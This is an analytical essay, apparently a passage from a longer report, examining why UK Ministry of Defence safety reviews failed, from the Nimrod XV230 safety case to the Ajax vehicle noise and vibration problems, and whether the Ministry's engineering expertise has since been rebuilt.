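According to a companion page, *Airworthiness delegation*, a two-star officer spent a day in London in December 1992 warning seven staff that they faced dismissal if they kept complaining about wasted money and unsafe savings. The page also cites a letter of delegation in which one of the Chief Engineers whom Haddon-Cave praised told a subordinate to act on any threat to the safety of the aircraft "for which you are responsible". The campaigners infer that the subordinate was not permitted to report problems that affected every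 fleet.

That inference goes too far, because the passage they quote doesn't forbid him to report anything. But the passage, which comes from the earlier letter, doesn't tell him what to do about a danger outside his control. The Defence Secretary's 1999 letter to Cowan told him to report any such danger to the Defence Secretary and other senior people.

If the threats of dismissal happened as described, they would be much stronger evidence against a golden period, because they would show the organisation silencing its safety staff. But the campaigners' account is one side of a bitter dispute, and Haddon-Cave dates that Chief Engineer's tenure from 1994, after the incident. The audits would be the best test of the campaigners' case, since reports written at the time are more reliable than either side's recollections.

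Haddon-Cave's own chapter contains evidence that the problems began before the date he gives. It describes repeated defence cuts after the end of the Cold War, which left a growing gap between the logistics budgets and the real cost of the work. It reports that the RAF lost more than half of its flight safety staff after a reorganisation in 1996. It also quotes a review of the Nimrod fleet, dated 24 July 1998, which found "low manning levels, declining experience" and crews trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". The government published the Strategic Defence Review that same month, too late to have caused any of these problems.

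Officials at the time dismissed the Nimrod report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave treats it as a warning that the Ministry ignored after 1998, while the campaigners attach it to their page as evidence against him.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if funding, staffing and engineers' authority declined at different times. Money for support was tight in the 1990s, and the Ministry had been losing engineers since at least the 1980s, but the Chief Engineer could still summon and question an officer until 2000. Haddon-Cave may be right about when RAF engineers lost their authority, even if the campaigners are right that money had been short and warnings ignored for years.

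The right remedy depends on when the system began to fail. If it worked until 1998, the Ministry could repair much of the damage by bringing back a powerful Chief Engineer and his reviews. If it was already failing under the Chief Engineers, a new one would also need enough money and staff to act on what the reviews found, and junior engineers would need some protection when they reported bad news.

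## Whether missing expertise explains the safety case reviews that failed

By 2004 the Ministry had fewer engineers, and in the RAF they had less authority, but that does not establish why a particular review went wrong. The review of the Nimrod safety case is the best to examine, because Haddon-Cave investigated it closely and found fault with every organisation that took part. The project team may not have known enough to judge the safety case. It may have known enough but been distracted by savings and reorganisation. Or the knowledge may have been available and nobody used it. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, hiring more engineers would not help much if the existing ones did not read the documents.

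### The fire

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The aircraft exploded and all fourteen people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it started in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

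The heat came from a pipe called the cross-feed duct. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers summary, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. It ran through the bottom of a bay beside a fuel tank, close to fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave put the hot pipes' temperature at 400 degrees.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the executive summary of the Nimrod Review, traces the danger to three design changes over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a second hot-air system (the SCP) in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. After that, fuel could reach the hot pipes from a leaking joint or from an overflow during refuelling. Someone reviewing only the 1989 change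 might have missed this, because the duct was already there and the new equipment was not hot. A safety case for the whole aircraft was a chance to look at all three changes together.

### How the safety case passed

BAE Systems began work on the Nimrod safety case in 2001, although the Ministry's regulations did not make safety cases compulsory for military aircraft until September 2002. The company identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. The Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third phase and finished in 2005. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The project team made the final decisions about the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, so Haddon-Cave's description of the safety case in his 2017 speech as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer is too simple.

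The project team had a relatively junior person manage the work and did not supervise that person adequately. It also failed to get enough help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. According to Haddon-Cave, nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

When BAE Systems handed over its work, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "Open", which normally means they needed more work, and 30 per cent were "Unclassified", which means they had no risk rating. Some hazards were both, so between 40 and nearly 70 per cent were unfinished. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had made only a vague recommendation for further work.

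BAE Systems presented the results at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team accepted the work. Haddon-Cave told his 2017 audience that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". He had already recommended in the Review that people use PowerPoint less, because it led audiences to watch instead of think.

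QinetiQ should have been the safeguard, but the person it sent to the critical handover meeting was inadequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions. It had never clarified its role, and had not checked whether BAE Systems had rated the risks properly or included evidence in its reports. It then signed off the work without reading any of those reports. The project team's own rules required an independent safety adviser to audit the case, but the team had not properly appointed one, so QinetiQ's sign-off also took the place of that audit.

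The project team then had to decide what to do about the hazards that BAE Systems had left unresolved. It rated the danger from the hot-air ducts (Hazard H73 in the safety case) as "Tolerable". Parallel Project Training quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the team made these decisions on a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis".

Much of this went wrong at steps that needed no engineering judgement. Anyone could have counted the open hazards on the list. Even if BAE Systems kept quiet about them in the meetings, the project team had the company's reports and could have had someone read them. The mistake over H73 was different, because the team looked at the hazard and misjudged it.

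### One hazard, five questions

In British practice, an owner can call a serious risk tolerable only after reducing it as far as reasonably practicable. The team therefore needed evidence that a fire was very unlikely and a reason for not doing more to prevent it. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

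Thirty years without this kind of fire is some evidence of safety, but a reviewer can calculate that it is weak. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without one. If such fires happened at random about once every 100,000 hours, the expected number over those 300,000 hours would be three, and the chance of having none would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The clean record is therefore good reason to doubt that fires are more frequent than one in 100,000 hours, but it can't rule out that rate or a lower one. For this fleet, one fire in 100,000 hours would mean one every ten years on average.

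A reviewer could then ask how much it was worth spending to prevent such a fire. With fourteen people aboard, one fire every ten years would mean an average of 1.4 deaths a year. If officials valued preventing a death at £2 million, they should have been willing to spend at least £2.8 million a year to remove the hazard. These figures are only illustrative, and the true rate could have been much lower. But a team that did this calculation would have seen that the flying record did not settle whether the hazard was worth removing. It would also have had to explain why, for example, it didn't fit a fire suppression system in the bay, an omission the safety case did not address.

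The record was also a poor guide to the future. The early flights took place before the aircraft had permanent refuelling equipment. The aircraft were now older, and the RAF was using them heavily over Iraq and Afghanistan. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm, according to Haddon-Cave. In November 2004 an SCP duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which he thought should have been a "wake up call".

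An intelligent customer could have asked a question about the duct for each ability in ONR's definition, and some of these questions need much more expertise than others.

| Ability | A question about the duct | What the questioner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that work is needed | A hot-air duct has burst on XV227. Is our rating of H73 still right? | That the safety case covers this duct |
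| Specify the work | Where can fuel reach a hot pipe, including during refuelling in flight? | How the fuel system behaves and how crews use it |
| Set standards | What evidence would make a fire tolerable in a place the crew can't reach? | How to judge rare but catastrophic risks |
| Supervise the work | Which hazards are still open, and why? | Almost nothing |
| Review and accept it | What is the evidence for the rating of H73? | Little to ask the question, a good deal to judge the answer |

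An ordinary project manager could have asked the question about supervision, and probably the one about XV227 if someone had told him what the safety case contained. The question about refuelling needed more expertise, but a flight engineer or mechanic at Kinloss might have raised it because, unlike a safety consultant, they dealt with fuel overflows in their work. The question about standards needed a safety engineer.

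The Ministry could also have looked for warnings in its own records. Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* criticises it for not analysing past failures of the ducts. Someone had to decide to do this analysis and find the time, and the Ministry no longer had many of the analysts who used to do such work for the RAF.

### Did the team know enough?

The rating of H73 is the best evidence that the team did not know enough. The hazard involved hot pipes, fuel, a bay the crew couldn't enter and no means of putting out a fire, so competent people were less likely to misjudge it than most hazards. The team also chose a junior person to manage the task, which suggests that it had few experienced safety engineers to spare. The official in charge of safety at the Defence Logistics Organisation had warned two years earlier that such people were becoming scarce.

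A good aircraft engineer may also lack the skills to review a safety case. Tim Kelly, a safety specialist at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave quotes, lists an imbalance of skills among seven traps in safety cases. A safety case needs someone who can build the argument and someone who can challenge its assumptions, and too often the challenger is missing. The Nimrod team worked on its safety case when these had only recently become compulsory, so few of its members can have had much practice at challenging one.

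But the team's leader was a qualified aeronautical engineer. He was also among those who argued in 2004 for keeping the RAF's airworthiness monitoring group, which makes it hard to believe that he neither understood airworthiness nor cared about it.

A second difficulty is that the two companies also failed, though both had expertise to sell. BAE Systems, the successor of the firms that had designed the ducts, missed the danger. QinetiQ, which had inherited many of the government's own research scientists, signed without reading the reports. If a shortage of expertise were the main cause, the organisations with the most expertise ought to have done better than the project team. Haddon-Cave's summary gives no sign that they did. He held QinetiQ responsible for only "a share" of the failure, but its role was only to advise.

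Supporters of in-house engineering could answer that the companies' engineers knew enough but had the wrong incentives. BAE Systems wanted the customer to accept its work, and QinetiQ wanted further business. That would explain why the companies did badly, but it wouldn't show that the Ministry's engineers were competent. It would also make the Ministry's competence more important, because nobody else involved had a strong reason to find the flaw.

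### Was the team distracted?

Haddon-Cave's own explanation relies heavily on distraction. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* he says the financial cuts and reorganisations after 1998 "go some way to explaining (whilst not excusing)" the personal failures of the team leader, George Baber, and Wing Commander Michael Eagles, a member of his team. He thought both men were so preoccupied with delivering savings and change that they gave the safety case materially less attention than they should have.

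The phrase "some way" allows for other causes, and "whilst not excusing" means he thought the two men could still have done their jobs. But elsewhere in the same chapter he makes a stronger claim, calling the organisational failures "a significant causal factor" in the loss of the aircraft.

Besides making the savings required by the Strategic Goal, the team had to support aircraft flying in two wars and keep them in service past their planned retirement, because their replacements were late. Witnesses described the team leader's job as "awesome". In April 2000 the Treasury told the Prime Minister that the Defence Logistics Organisation had given the leaders of 50 teams responsibility for £2.75 billion of spending, an average of £55 million each. Leaders could expect immediate trouble for overspending, but none for years if they neglected a safety case.

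Career incentives also favoured saving money. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that mastering airworthiness had mattered most under one of the last Chief Engineers, but that by 2004 promotion depended on controlling the budget. Officers on two-year postings saw that their superiors noticed savings. The Nimrod team had helped to apply a cost-cutting method called "leaning" at Kinloss, although Haddon-Cave saw no obvious scope for it there.

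Lack of time is a good explanation of why the team did not examine every hazard in depth, but not of why nobody looked at the list and saw how many hazards were open. That would have taken an afternoon in a project that lasted about four years. Distraction must therefore also mean that the leader had learned from his superiors' questions which subjects mattered, and that safety cases weren't among them.

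Like the shortage of engineers, this explanation does not easily account for the two companies' part in the failure. The Strategic Goal did not apply to BAE Systems or QinetiQ, and neither had been through the Ministry's reorganisations, though QinetiQ had changed when it left government. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems also rushed its work and cut corners, but it may have done so simply because its customer was not checking.

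Haddon-Cave admitted that many of his criticisms were not new, and that Lord Cullen had heard similar ones in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A chief inspector's deputy called the use of outside consultants to write railway safety cases "completely ineffective". A former inspector, Major Holden, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The railways had plenty of upheaval, but they did not have the Defence Logistics Organisation's savings target, so bad reviews can happen without the Ministry's cuts. The cuts may still have made a common failure more likely or more severe.

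The campaigners who dispute Haddon-Cave's dates also claim, on their page *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, that the 20 per cent savings had little or no effect on airworthiness, and that the real damage was done by three successive cuts of 28 per cent to the airworthiness budget from 1991. Three such cuts would leave about 37 per cent of the original budget. The page says that a 1992 official report on the Chinook helicopter mentions that year's cut. If the figures are right, the Nimrod team inherited a system that had already lost much of its capacity, and the pressure on the team's leader after 2000 was a later and perhaps smaller problem. But cuts of that size would be evidence of missing resources and would not explain why the team failed to read reports it had paid for.

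### Did people fail to use what they knew?

A failure to use available expertise accounts for the most facts. The project team did not follow its own Safety Management Plan. QinetiQ gave its sign-off contrary to the regulations and standards that governed its work. The people at Kinloss knew how their aircraft leaked and how crews refuelled them, but nobody asked them. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team "outsourced its thinking", which implies that its members could have thought for themselves.

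In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, a company that had worked on the safety review from 2001 to 2004 acknowledged failings "in our application of our internal processes and procedures". By this account, the company had sound procedures but its staff did not follow them. A company has an interest in saying this, because a lapse is easier to correct than a lack of ability, but the admission fits what Haddon-Cave found.

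Having three organisations involved may have made things worse. Suppose a serious error gets past a careful reviewer 20 per cent of the time. Three reviewers who each check the work independently would all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third only confirm that the first has signed, the error still gets through 20 per cent of the time. The Ministry paid for two firms and staffed a project team, but it probably got less than one proper review. Each party had a plausible reason to assume that another had checked, since BAE Systems knew the design, QinetiQ was independent and the project team was the customer.

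Safety reviews also fail outside defence and without outsourcing. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case with the written food-safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of illness. The plan made physically impossible claims about cooling meat and left out the bought-in products that caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected the butcher missed these faults, even though they were public employees, independent of the butcher, and checking such plans was part of their job. Their failure counts against the view that employing reviewers directly is enough, and against relying on independent inspectors.

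The strongest evidence on the other side, that the team lacked knowledge and did not ignore it, is the team leader's own account. According to a BBC report of the inquest, copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he described a meeting in August 2004 at which the team and BAE Systems put the hazards into categories. He accepted that a mistake had been made in assessing them, but said that nobody would have passed the aircraft as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now.

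He may well have been describing honestly what the people at the meeting knew, but they could have found out more. The position of the duct was on the drawings and visible on the aircraft, and the fuel leaks were in the maintenance records. Some things, such as exactly how fuel overflowed during refuelling, may have been hard to establish before the accident, and Haddon-Cave relied on new evidence for that. But a reviewer did not need to know the fuel's exact route to ask what would happen if some of it reached the duct. Three months after the meeting, the burst duct on XV227 gave the team another reason to ask.

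The evidence best supports different explanations for different mistakes. People signed the case without reading it because they assumed the aircraft was safe and saw the exercise as paperwork. Inside the Ministry, pressure to save money helped that attitude persist and left nobody above the team leader to challenge it. Missing expertise is the most plausible reason for the rating of H73 and for the team's failure to ask BAE Systems better questions at the start. This explanation has the least direct evidence, because Haddon-Cave's summary describes what the team did but contains little about its members' training.

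This weakens the idea of an intelligent customer less than it may seem to, because such a customer has to use its knowledge as well as have it. An organisation that has never had to challenge a manufacturer may not notice that it is unable to. Still, if nothing else had changed, five more engineers in 2003 would probably have joined a team that was treating the safety case as a formality.

Haddon-Cave's remedies suggest that he saw it in much the same way. He did ask for better staffing, but his recommendations for safety cases were mainly about who does the thinking and how they approach it. He wanted the services or the regulator to draw up safety cases in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics, and he wanted the Ministry to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would not start by assuming the equipment is safe. He also wanted the regulator to own each risk case,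 which has a drawback he does not discuss in the speech, because a regulator that owns a safety argument is badly placed to give an independent opinion on it.

### When the reviewer can't refuse

The Nimrod team had the authority to reject the safety case but didn't. A 1998 dispute suggests a different problem, in which the contract required a proper review and somebody in the Ministry waived it. *Waiving a Critical Design Review*, from the same campaigners, describes this review as the stage at which the Ministry examines a complete design and judges whether it can do its job safely. The contract made one of the company's payments depend on passing it.

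The campaigners say a line manager with no technical background waived the review for the installation of equipment in an aircraft and paid the company in full, although the design had known deficiencies. They say he had no delegated technical or financial authority to approve the review or the payment, and they call the payment fraud. They base this on an attached minute. The campaigners were party to a long quarrel with the Ministry, and the manager's side is not given.

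If the account is accurate, the Ministry had enough expertise up to the moment of decision. Somebody knew enough to require a design review and tie money to it, and somebody found the deficiencies. More engineers would not have helped unless one of them could have stopped the payment. The date also matters, because the Defence Logistics Organisation and its savings target did not yet exist in 1998. The engineers in this case seem to have had the information but too little authority to act on it. Headcounts would not reveal that problem, or the one on the Nimrod, where the team leader had authority but was missing information.

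### What one accident can show

Haddon-Cave's findings about the physical cause are strong, considering how little wreckage investigators recovered. They had to cut their work short because the enemy was close to the crash site, but they had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment. A Board of Inquiry spent seven months on the evidence and identified the duct as the source of ignition. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and the United States Air Force Safety Center confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

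The source of the fuel is less certain. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking joint, and then by damage from a failure of the duct. The coroner reached a different conclusion, which Haddon-Cave rejected. BAE Systems told reporters that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair for the source of the fuel, but it matters little for the safety case, because all of these explanations involve fuel meeting a hot duct and a proper assessment of H73 would have had to deal with each of them.

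The claim that a good safety case would have prevented the accident is less certain. Parallel Project Training reprints without qualification the claim that the loss "would have been avoided" with proper skill, care and attention. The team would have had to find the hazard, persuade the people with the money to act, and get the danger dealt with across the fleet before the accident in September 2006, about twenty months after the safety case was finished. The Defence Logistics Organisation had already reported that lack of funds was holding up some safety modifications. But restricting the use of the duct until engineers had a permanent remedy would have been a cheap option. The claim is therefore probably right, though an inquiry cannot confirm what would have happened.

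It is harder still to explain why the reviewers failed. An accident on this scale has many causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. Haddon-Cave lists seven, from the 1960s design to the refuelling on the day, and notes that XV230 would probably have been out of service by then if its replacement had not been late. The late replacement was a cause of the accident in that sense, but it does not explain why QinetiQ didn't read the reports.

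The inquiry also looked at one project team. About 100 teams worked under the same kind of targets, and the others did not lose an aircraft in this way. Their safety cases were not necessarily better, since a bad safety case does no harm until the hazard it missed occurs. The Nimrod flew for thirty years with the duct in place. Haddon-Cave thought that many military safety cases had the same faults. He wrote that consultants who had never seen the equipment turned out "bumpf" in back offices, that some documents were long partly to justify the invoice, and that secretaries had prepared some of them. If he was right, the crash was partly bad luck. But he does not say how many safety cases he examined, so his view of how common the faults were remains an impression.

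Haddon-Cave's terms of reference also shaped his answer. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, ministers asked him to assess "where responsibility lies for any failures". An investigator with that task will naturally trace a failure to decisions and the people who made them, and pay less attention to other teams that made the same decisions without consequence. He criticised ten individuals: three at BAE Systems, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of the Defence Logistics Organisation. It was much easier to see which hazard mattered in 2009 than in 2004, when H73 was one entry in a long list.

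The Ministry could have tested the explanations better by comparing teams. It could have asked experienced engineers to re-examine a sample of hazards from each of the safety cases that, say, 30 teams accepted between 2002 and 2005. If teams with more safety engineers had accepted fewer errors, missing expertise would look like an important cause. If teams with larger savings targets had accepted more errors, distraction would look like one. If neither had made much difference, and teams everywhere had been signing reports they hadn't read, the main problem would have been the attitude that Haddon-Cave called a "general malaise". Thirty teams would be a small sample, but the staffing records and hazard lists should have existed at the time.

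Without such a study, people have to rely heavily on one accident, that of the Nimrod. ONR's *Safety cases*, the nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, devotes an appendix to the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Ministry's manual on safety cases for aircraft, uses it to teach the common pitfalls. The case is a good example of how a review can fail, and readers of those guides will know to look for open hazards. But they can't learn from it how often reviews fail, or whether a better-staffed team would have caught the error.

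## Whether the Ministry has rebuilt its expertise since 2014

In April 2014, ten years after the Nimrod team accepted the aircraft's safety case, the Ministry tried to regain some of the skill it had lost. It had abandoned its plan for a private company to run Defence Equipment and Support, and instead made the organisation an executive agency (a body that runs its own affairs but stays inside the Ministry) with some freedom from the Treasury's limits on pay. The agency also hired private firms to improve its management systems.

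Those firms could help a manager see whether a project was running late, but not whether its gearbox was sound. The freedom on pay was more promising for engineering, because the agency could use it to hire engineers trained in industry.

The Ministry can hire engineers with general skills fairly quickly, but knowledge of particular equipment builds up only while people stay. A vibration specialist hired from a car maker could spot a missing measurement in a test report on her first day, but she wouldn't know that eight years earlier her predecessor had accepted a weak bracket on condition that mechanics replaced it every year. If he wrote that down, she might find it within weeks. Otherwise, she would probably find out when a bracket broke.

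Training engineers from the start of their careers also depends on keeping them. Suppose the agency wants 100 engineers with ten years' experience a decade from now. If 8 per cent leave each year, 43 per cent of recruits will remain by then (0.92¹⁰), so it must recruit about 230 today. If 15 per cent leave each year, only 20 per cent will remain and it must recruit about 510. A year without recruitment creates a gap that moves up through the organisation, and the agency can fill it later only by hiring from employers who did recruit that year.

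### What the agency's own figures show

Defence Equipment & Support had 12,460 civilian and military staff in 2024–25, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025). They ran 706 projects and 2,727 contracts, which is about 18 people per project and fewer than five per contract. The agency placed 915 of those contracts during the year, or nearly four every working day, and each needed someone to specify the work.

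The total includes accountants and contract managers, so it is a poor guide to how many people could judge a design. It is also hard to compare with the 27,000 staff of the Defence Logistics Organisation in 2004 because the work has changed; for example, a separate agency now handles submarines.

Most of the agency's headline figures measure delivery. It reported reaching 90 per cent of its strategic milestones on time or early, and it handed over equipment worth £3.83 billion. The largest item, at £857 million, was the Army's new Ajax armoured vehicle. The chief executive listed the 95th Ajax among the year's successful deliveries, a count that was correct but didn't depend on whether the vehicles were safe to use. Eight months after that financial year ended, the Army stopped an exercise because soldiers were falling ill in Ajax vehicles.

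On 28 March 2025 the agency finished moving all its staff to a new way of working, in which each person belongs to a professional skills group and has a task manager and a "people coach". This partly reverses the reorganisation that Haddon-Cave criticised, in which the Ministry grouped people by project instead of by function. The change should help teams to share rare specialists, but those specialists may move on before they know any of the equipment well.

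The Defence Safety Authority, the Ministry's internal regulator, saw problems in maritime work during the change. The agency took control of staff and money away from its operating centres, which made it harder for them to keep enough suitably qualified and experienced personnel (SQEP). The new system for allocating work did not always assign people to the most important tasks. Some SQEP became people coaches, and a temporary freeze on staff moves added to short-term gaps in technical checking and contract oversight. The agency has since brought back some senior safety roles.

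Scores also fell in eight of the nine themes in the agency's staff survey, which nearly three-quarters of staff answered. The survey took place during an upheaval, so some of the fall may be temporary.

### What the safety regulators report

In its 2025–26 report, published in August 2026, the Defence Safety Authority rated eight defence organisations for safety on a scale of substantial, moderate, limited and unsatisfactory. Five, including Defence Equipment and Support, were rated "limited", and none was rated "substantial". The authority considered the shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff to be the most significant and persistent obstacle to improvement. Some posts were vacant, under-qualified people held others, and elsewhere a whole task depended on one expert.

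As a result, the authority wrote, organisations were "less able to clearly define requirements, critically challenge suppliers" and make informed decisions. These are close to the abilities in ONR's definition of an intelligent customer. The safety director of the Defence Logistics Organisation, who held a similar position, had given much the same warning about a shrinking pool of such people 24 years earlier, in 2002.

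Neither warning included a figure. A shortage can worsen even while staff numbers rise, if the need for staff grows faster, and the authority names growth in the equipment programme as one cause of the agency's difficulties. The regulators' evidence shows that the Ministry has too few people for its present work, but not that it has fewer than in 2014.

The authority also found progress at Defence Equipment and Support, which has written its first unified safety and environmental management system. The authority thinks this system could become an example for the rest of defence. Most of the agency's policies, processes and controls are now in place, but the remaining weaknesses include the number and competence of its staff. The agency therefore seems to have made more progress in rebuilding its rules than its workforce.

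Two other ratings are relevant to safety cases. The authority judged the Army's certification of equipment unsatisfactory because of long-standing shortages of money and resources and immature processes. It gave Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, a better rating of "moderate", but safety cases were Dstl's weakest area, and some of its safety arguments were out of date or poorly supported. This weakness is more worrying because other parts of the Ministry rely on Dstl for technical advice.

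New technology adds to the workload. The authority found that when organisations hurry a purchase or try to bypass the normal checks, the Ministry can accept equipment that doesn't comply with the law. Understaffed teams then have to deal with the safety problems while the equipment is in use, when changes cost more.

The Ministry's own limits on recruitment were also holding back its recovery. In 2025–26, a defence-wide recruitment pause was still limiting the organisation that runs its buildings and bases, and the authority blamed recruitment constraints for part of the shortage at Defence Equipment and Support. The authority asked the Ministry to fund safety-critical posts in line with the risks it faces. The Ministry could start by exempting those posts from any recruitment pause.

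### Nuclear work

The shortage extends to the people who produce nuclear safety cases. At the Clyde and Devonport naval bases the authority found too few SQEP staff, ageing buildings and problems with the underlying safety cases, though better governance and internal checks were stabilising the situation. It called the Navy's response to an earlier audit of the submarine fleet "first-class" and said regulators' pressure, enforcement and corrective work had brought measurable improvement. This is fair evidence for independent regulation, but outsiders can't check much of it, because the authority's reporting on the Defence Nuclear Organisation, which manages the submarine and warhead programmes, has a higher security classification.

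Demand for nuclear expertise is growing too. In March 2026 Jeremy Pocklington, the Ministry's most senior civil servant, told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee that nuclear work had taken 18 per cent of the defence budget in 2024–25 and would rise to between 20 and 25 per cent. Nine programmes would each cost more than £10 billion over their lives. One reason for the growth was that the Ministry was "re-establishing the capability to produce nuclear fuel", which its older forecasts had not included. Government had let this capability lapse, and Pocklington did not say how much it would cost to restore.

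The Ministry had problems when it took back the Atomic Weapons Establishment from private companies. After the establishment returned to the Ministry's accounts in 2021, auditors found that the Ministry could not produce enough evidence, in the time available, for £6.1 billion of spending on unfinished projects, some of it dating from 2007. Aneen Blackmore, the Ministry's director general of finance, blamed complex financial links with the establishment and old processes that nobody had tested well enough. She said the Ministry had since gathered the evidence and given most of it to the auditors, and would probably write off part of the sum.

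Those were accounting records, and engineers may have kept their knowledge even where invoices went missing. But a payment is usually easier to trace than a designer's reasons for choosing a particular weld. A department that takes back an outsourced function should expect to spend years learning what it has acquired.

### Ajax: the warnings of 2020

Ajax is the best test of whether the Ministry became a better customer, because most of the programme's troubles came after the Nimrod Review and the 2014 reforms. General Dynamics UK builds the six types of Ajax armoured vehicle to replace vehicles more than 40 years old. The Ministry agreed a firm price of £5.522 billion for 589 of them, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022). By December 2021 the Ministry had paid £3.167 billion and the Army had received 26 vehicles.

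The Ajax vehicles were loud and shook badly enough to injure people. Mönch's *AJAX “Not Fit For Purpose”, Says MoD Health and Safety Report* recorded that by 9 December 2021, 17 people who had worked on them were under specialist care for their hearing. The Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), by its director of health and safety, David King, explains how this happened.

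One difficulty began with the specification in the 2010 contract, which required the vehicles to meet the law when they entered service. This made the 2005 regulations on noise and vibration at work the formal standard. Those regulations limit a person's daily exposure, so a vehicle that vibrates badly can comply if its crew spends little enough time in it. Unless another clause set how long a crew must be able to ride, at what speed and over what ground, the Ministry had not specified what a reconnaissance vehicle needs.

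In 2014 the Ministry ordered production to overlap with testing. Committing early secured £600 million of efficiency savings and a £125 million discount. But testing fell behind schedule while production kept to it, and by the end of 2021 the company had assembled 143 vehicles. Any fault that testers found late could mean altering all of them, so officials had more reason to hope that a problem was minor.

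The Ministry issued its first formal safety notice about vibration in December 2018, after crews in General Dynamics' trials reported motion sickness. It told users to work out their maximum safe time in the vehicle with the company's calculator, based on factors such as speed and terrain. It wanted a design change in the longer term. King's team found no evidence that any engineering fix reached the vehicles while soldiers were exposed.

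Small errors in a calculator like this can cause large errors in the exposure time it allows. Under British rules, the time a person may spend on a vibrating vehicle falls with the square of the vibration. If the calculator's estimate is 20 per cent too low, it allows 1 ÷ 0.8², or 1.56 times, the safe period, and a crew that should stop after two hours carries on for just over three. With noise, every extra 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so an estimate 3 decibels too low allows twice the safe time.

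People in government suspected the calculator early on. King's chronology includes these warnings:

| Date | Who raised it | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Army trials unit | Vibration exceeded the limit on the first three days of a trial; vehicles need measuring instruments | The company accepted the need, but King's team found no evidence that it fitted any |
| January 2020 | Dstl | The calculator may underestimate noise and vibration | The calculator stayed in use |
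| February 2020 | Army trials unit | Postpone the next trials, because nobody has verified the calculator's data | Trials began on 9 March; crews could stop if they felt symptoms |
| May 2020 | Defence Safety Authority | A report entitled "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX" | The authority withdrew it three days later |
| 10 September 2020 | Institute of Naval Medicine | Cut the top speed from 30 to 20 km/h | Nobody did so |
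| 18 September 2020 | Dstl | An error in the calculator has exposed crews to much more noise than anyone thought | The Army postponed one set of trials, but a cavalry regiment trained in the vehicles until 6 November |

Dstl gave its first warning about six months before four soldiers went to the medical centre with vibration symptoms, the earliest cases that King's team could verify. The scientists, the trials unit and the Navy's doctors, who all worked for the government, raised specific concerns that were right on the main point.

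The Ministry lacked measurements. General Dynamics agreed in December 2019 that the vehicles needed instruments, but the agency did not commission the Navy's institute to take readings until August 2020. A more experienced project team might have refused to start the trials without instruments, and a team with its own would not have had to wait for the company.

The regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, did no better. It began a review of the programme's documents in March 2020 but withdrew the resulting report because of concerns about the quality of its evidence and a lack of consultation. Withdrawing the report was proper if the evidence was weak, but the authority had worked from documents when the important question was how much the vehicles shook.

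Defence Equipment and Support banned use of the vehicles on the move on 9 November 2020, after comparative trials at the Army's trials unit confirmed the noise. That was 52 days after Dstl reported the error in the calculator and nearly two years after the first safety notice. The same day, officials told the procurement minister's office about the noise and described it as a late discovery.

### What changed after the 2021 and 2023 reviews

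When the Ministry published King's findings in December 2021, a minister told MPs that the department had to act as an "informed and challenging customer" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). He also mentioned 13 formal reports on defence procurement over the previous 35 years. The Defence Secretary then commissioned a wider inquiry, because King had found failings in the Ministry's whole system for buying equipment.

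Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, published his inquiry into the Ajax vehicle in 2023. According to Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*, he found friction between Defence Equipment and Support and Dstl, whose experts raised technical and safety concerns that "were often not resolved to their satisfaction". Sheldon thought optimism had affected senior officials' judgement. He found errors of judgement but no misconduct. According to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*, a defence minister accepted that staff had been reluctant to raise genuine problems and that senior officials had sometimes been reluctant to listen.

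Sheldon describes a failure to use knowledge that people already had, much as on the Nimrod. The people at RAF Kinloss who knew how the Nimrod leaked never learned that there was a safety case, whereas Dstl's experts repeatedly warned about the problem. Hiring more experts would have produced more warnings, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have acted on those either.

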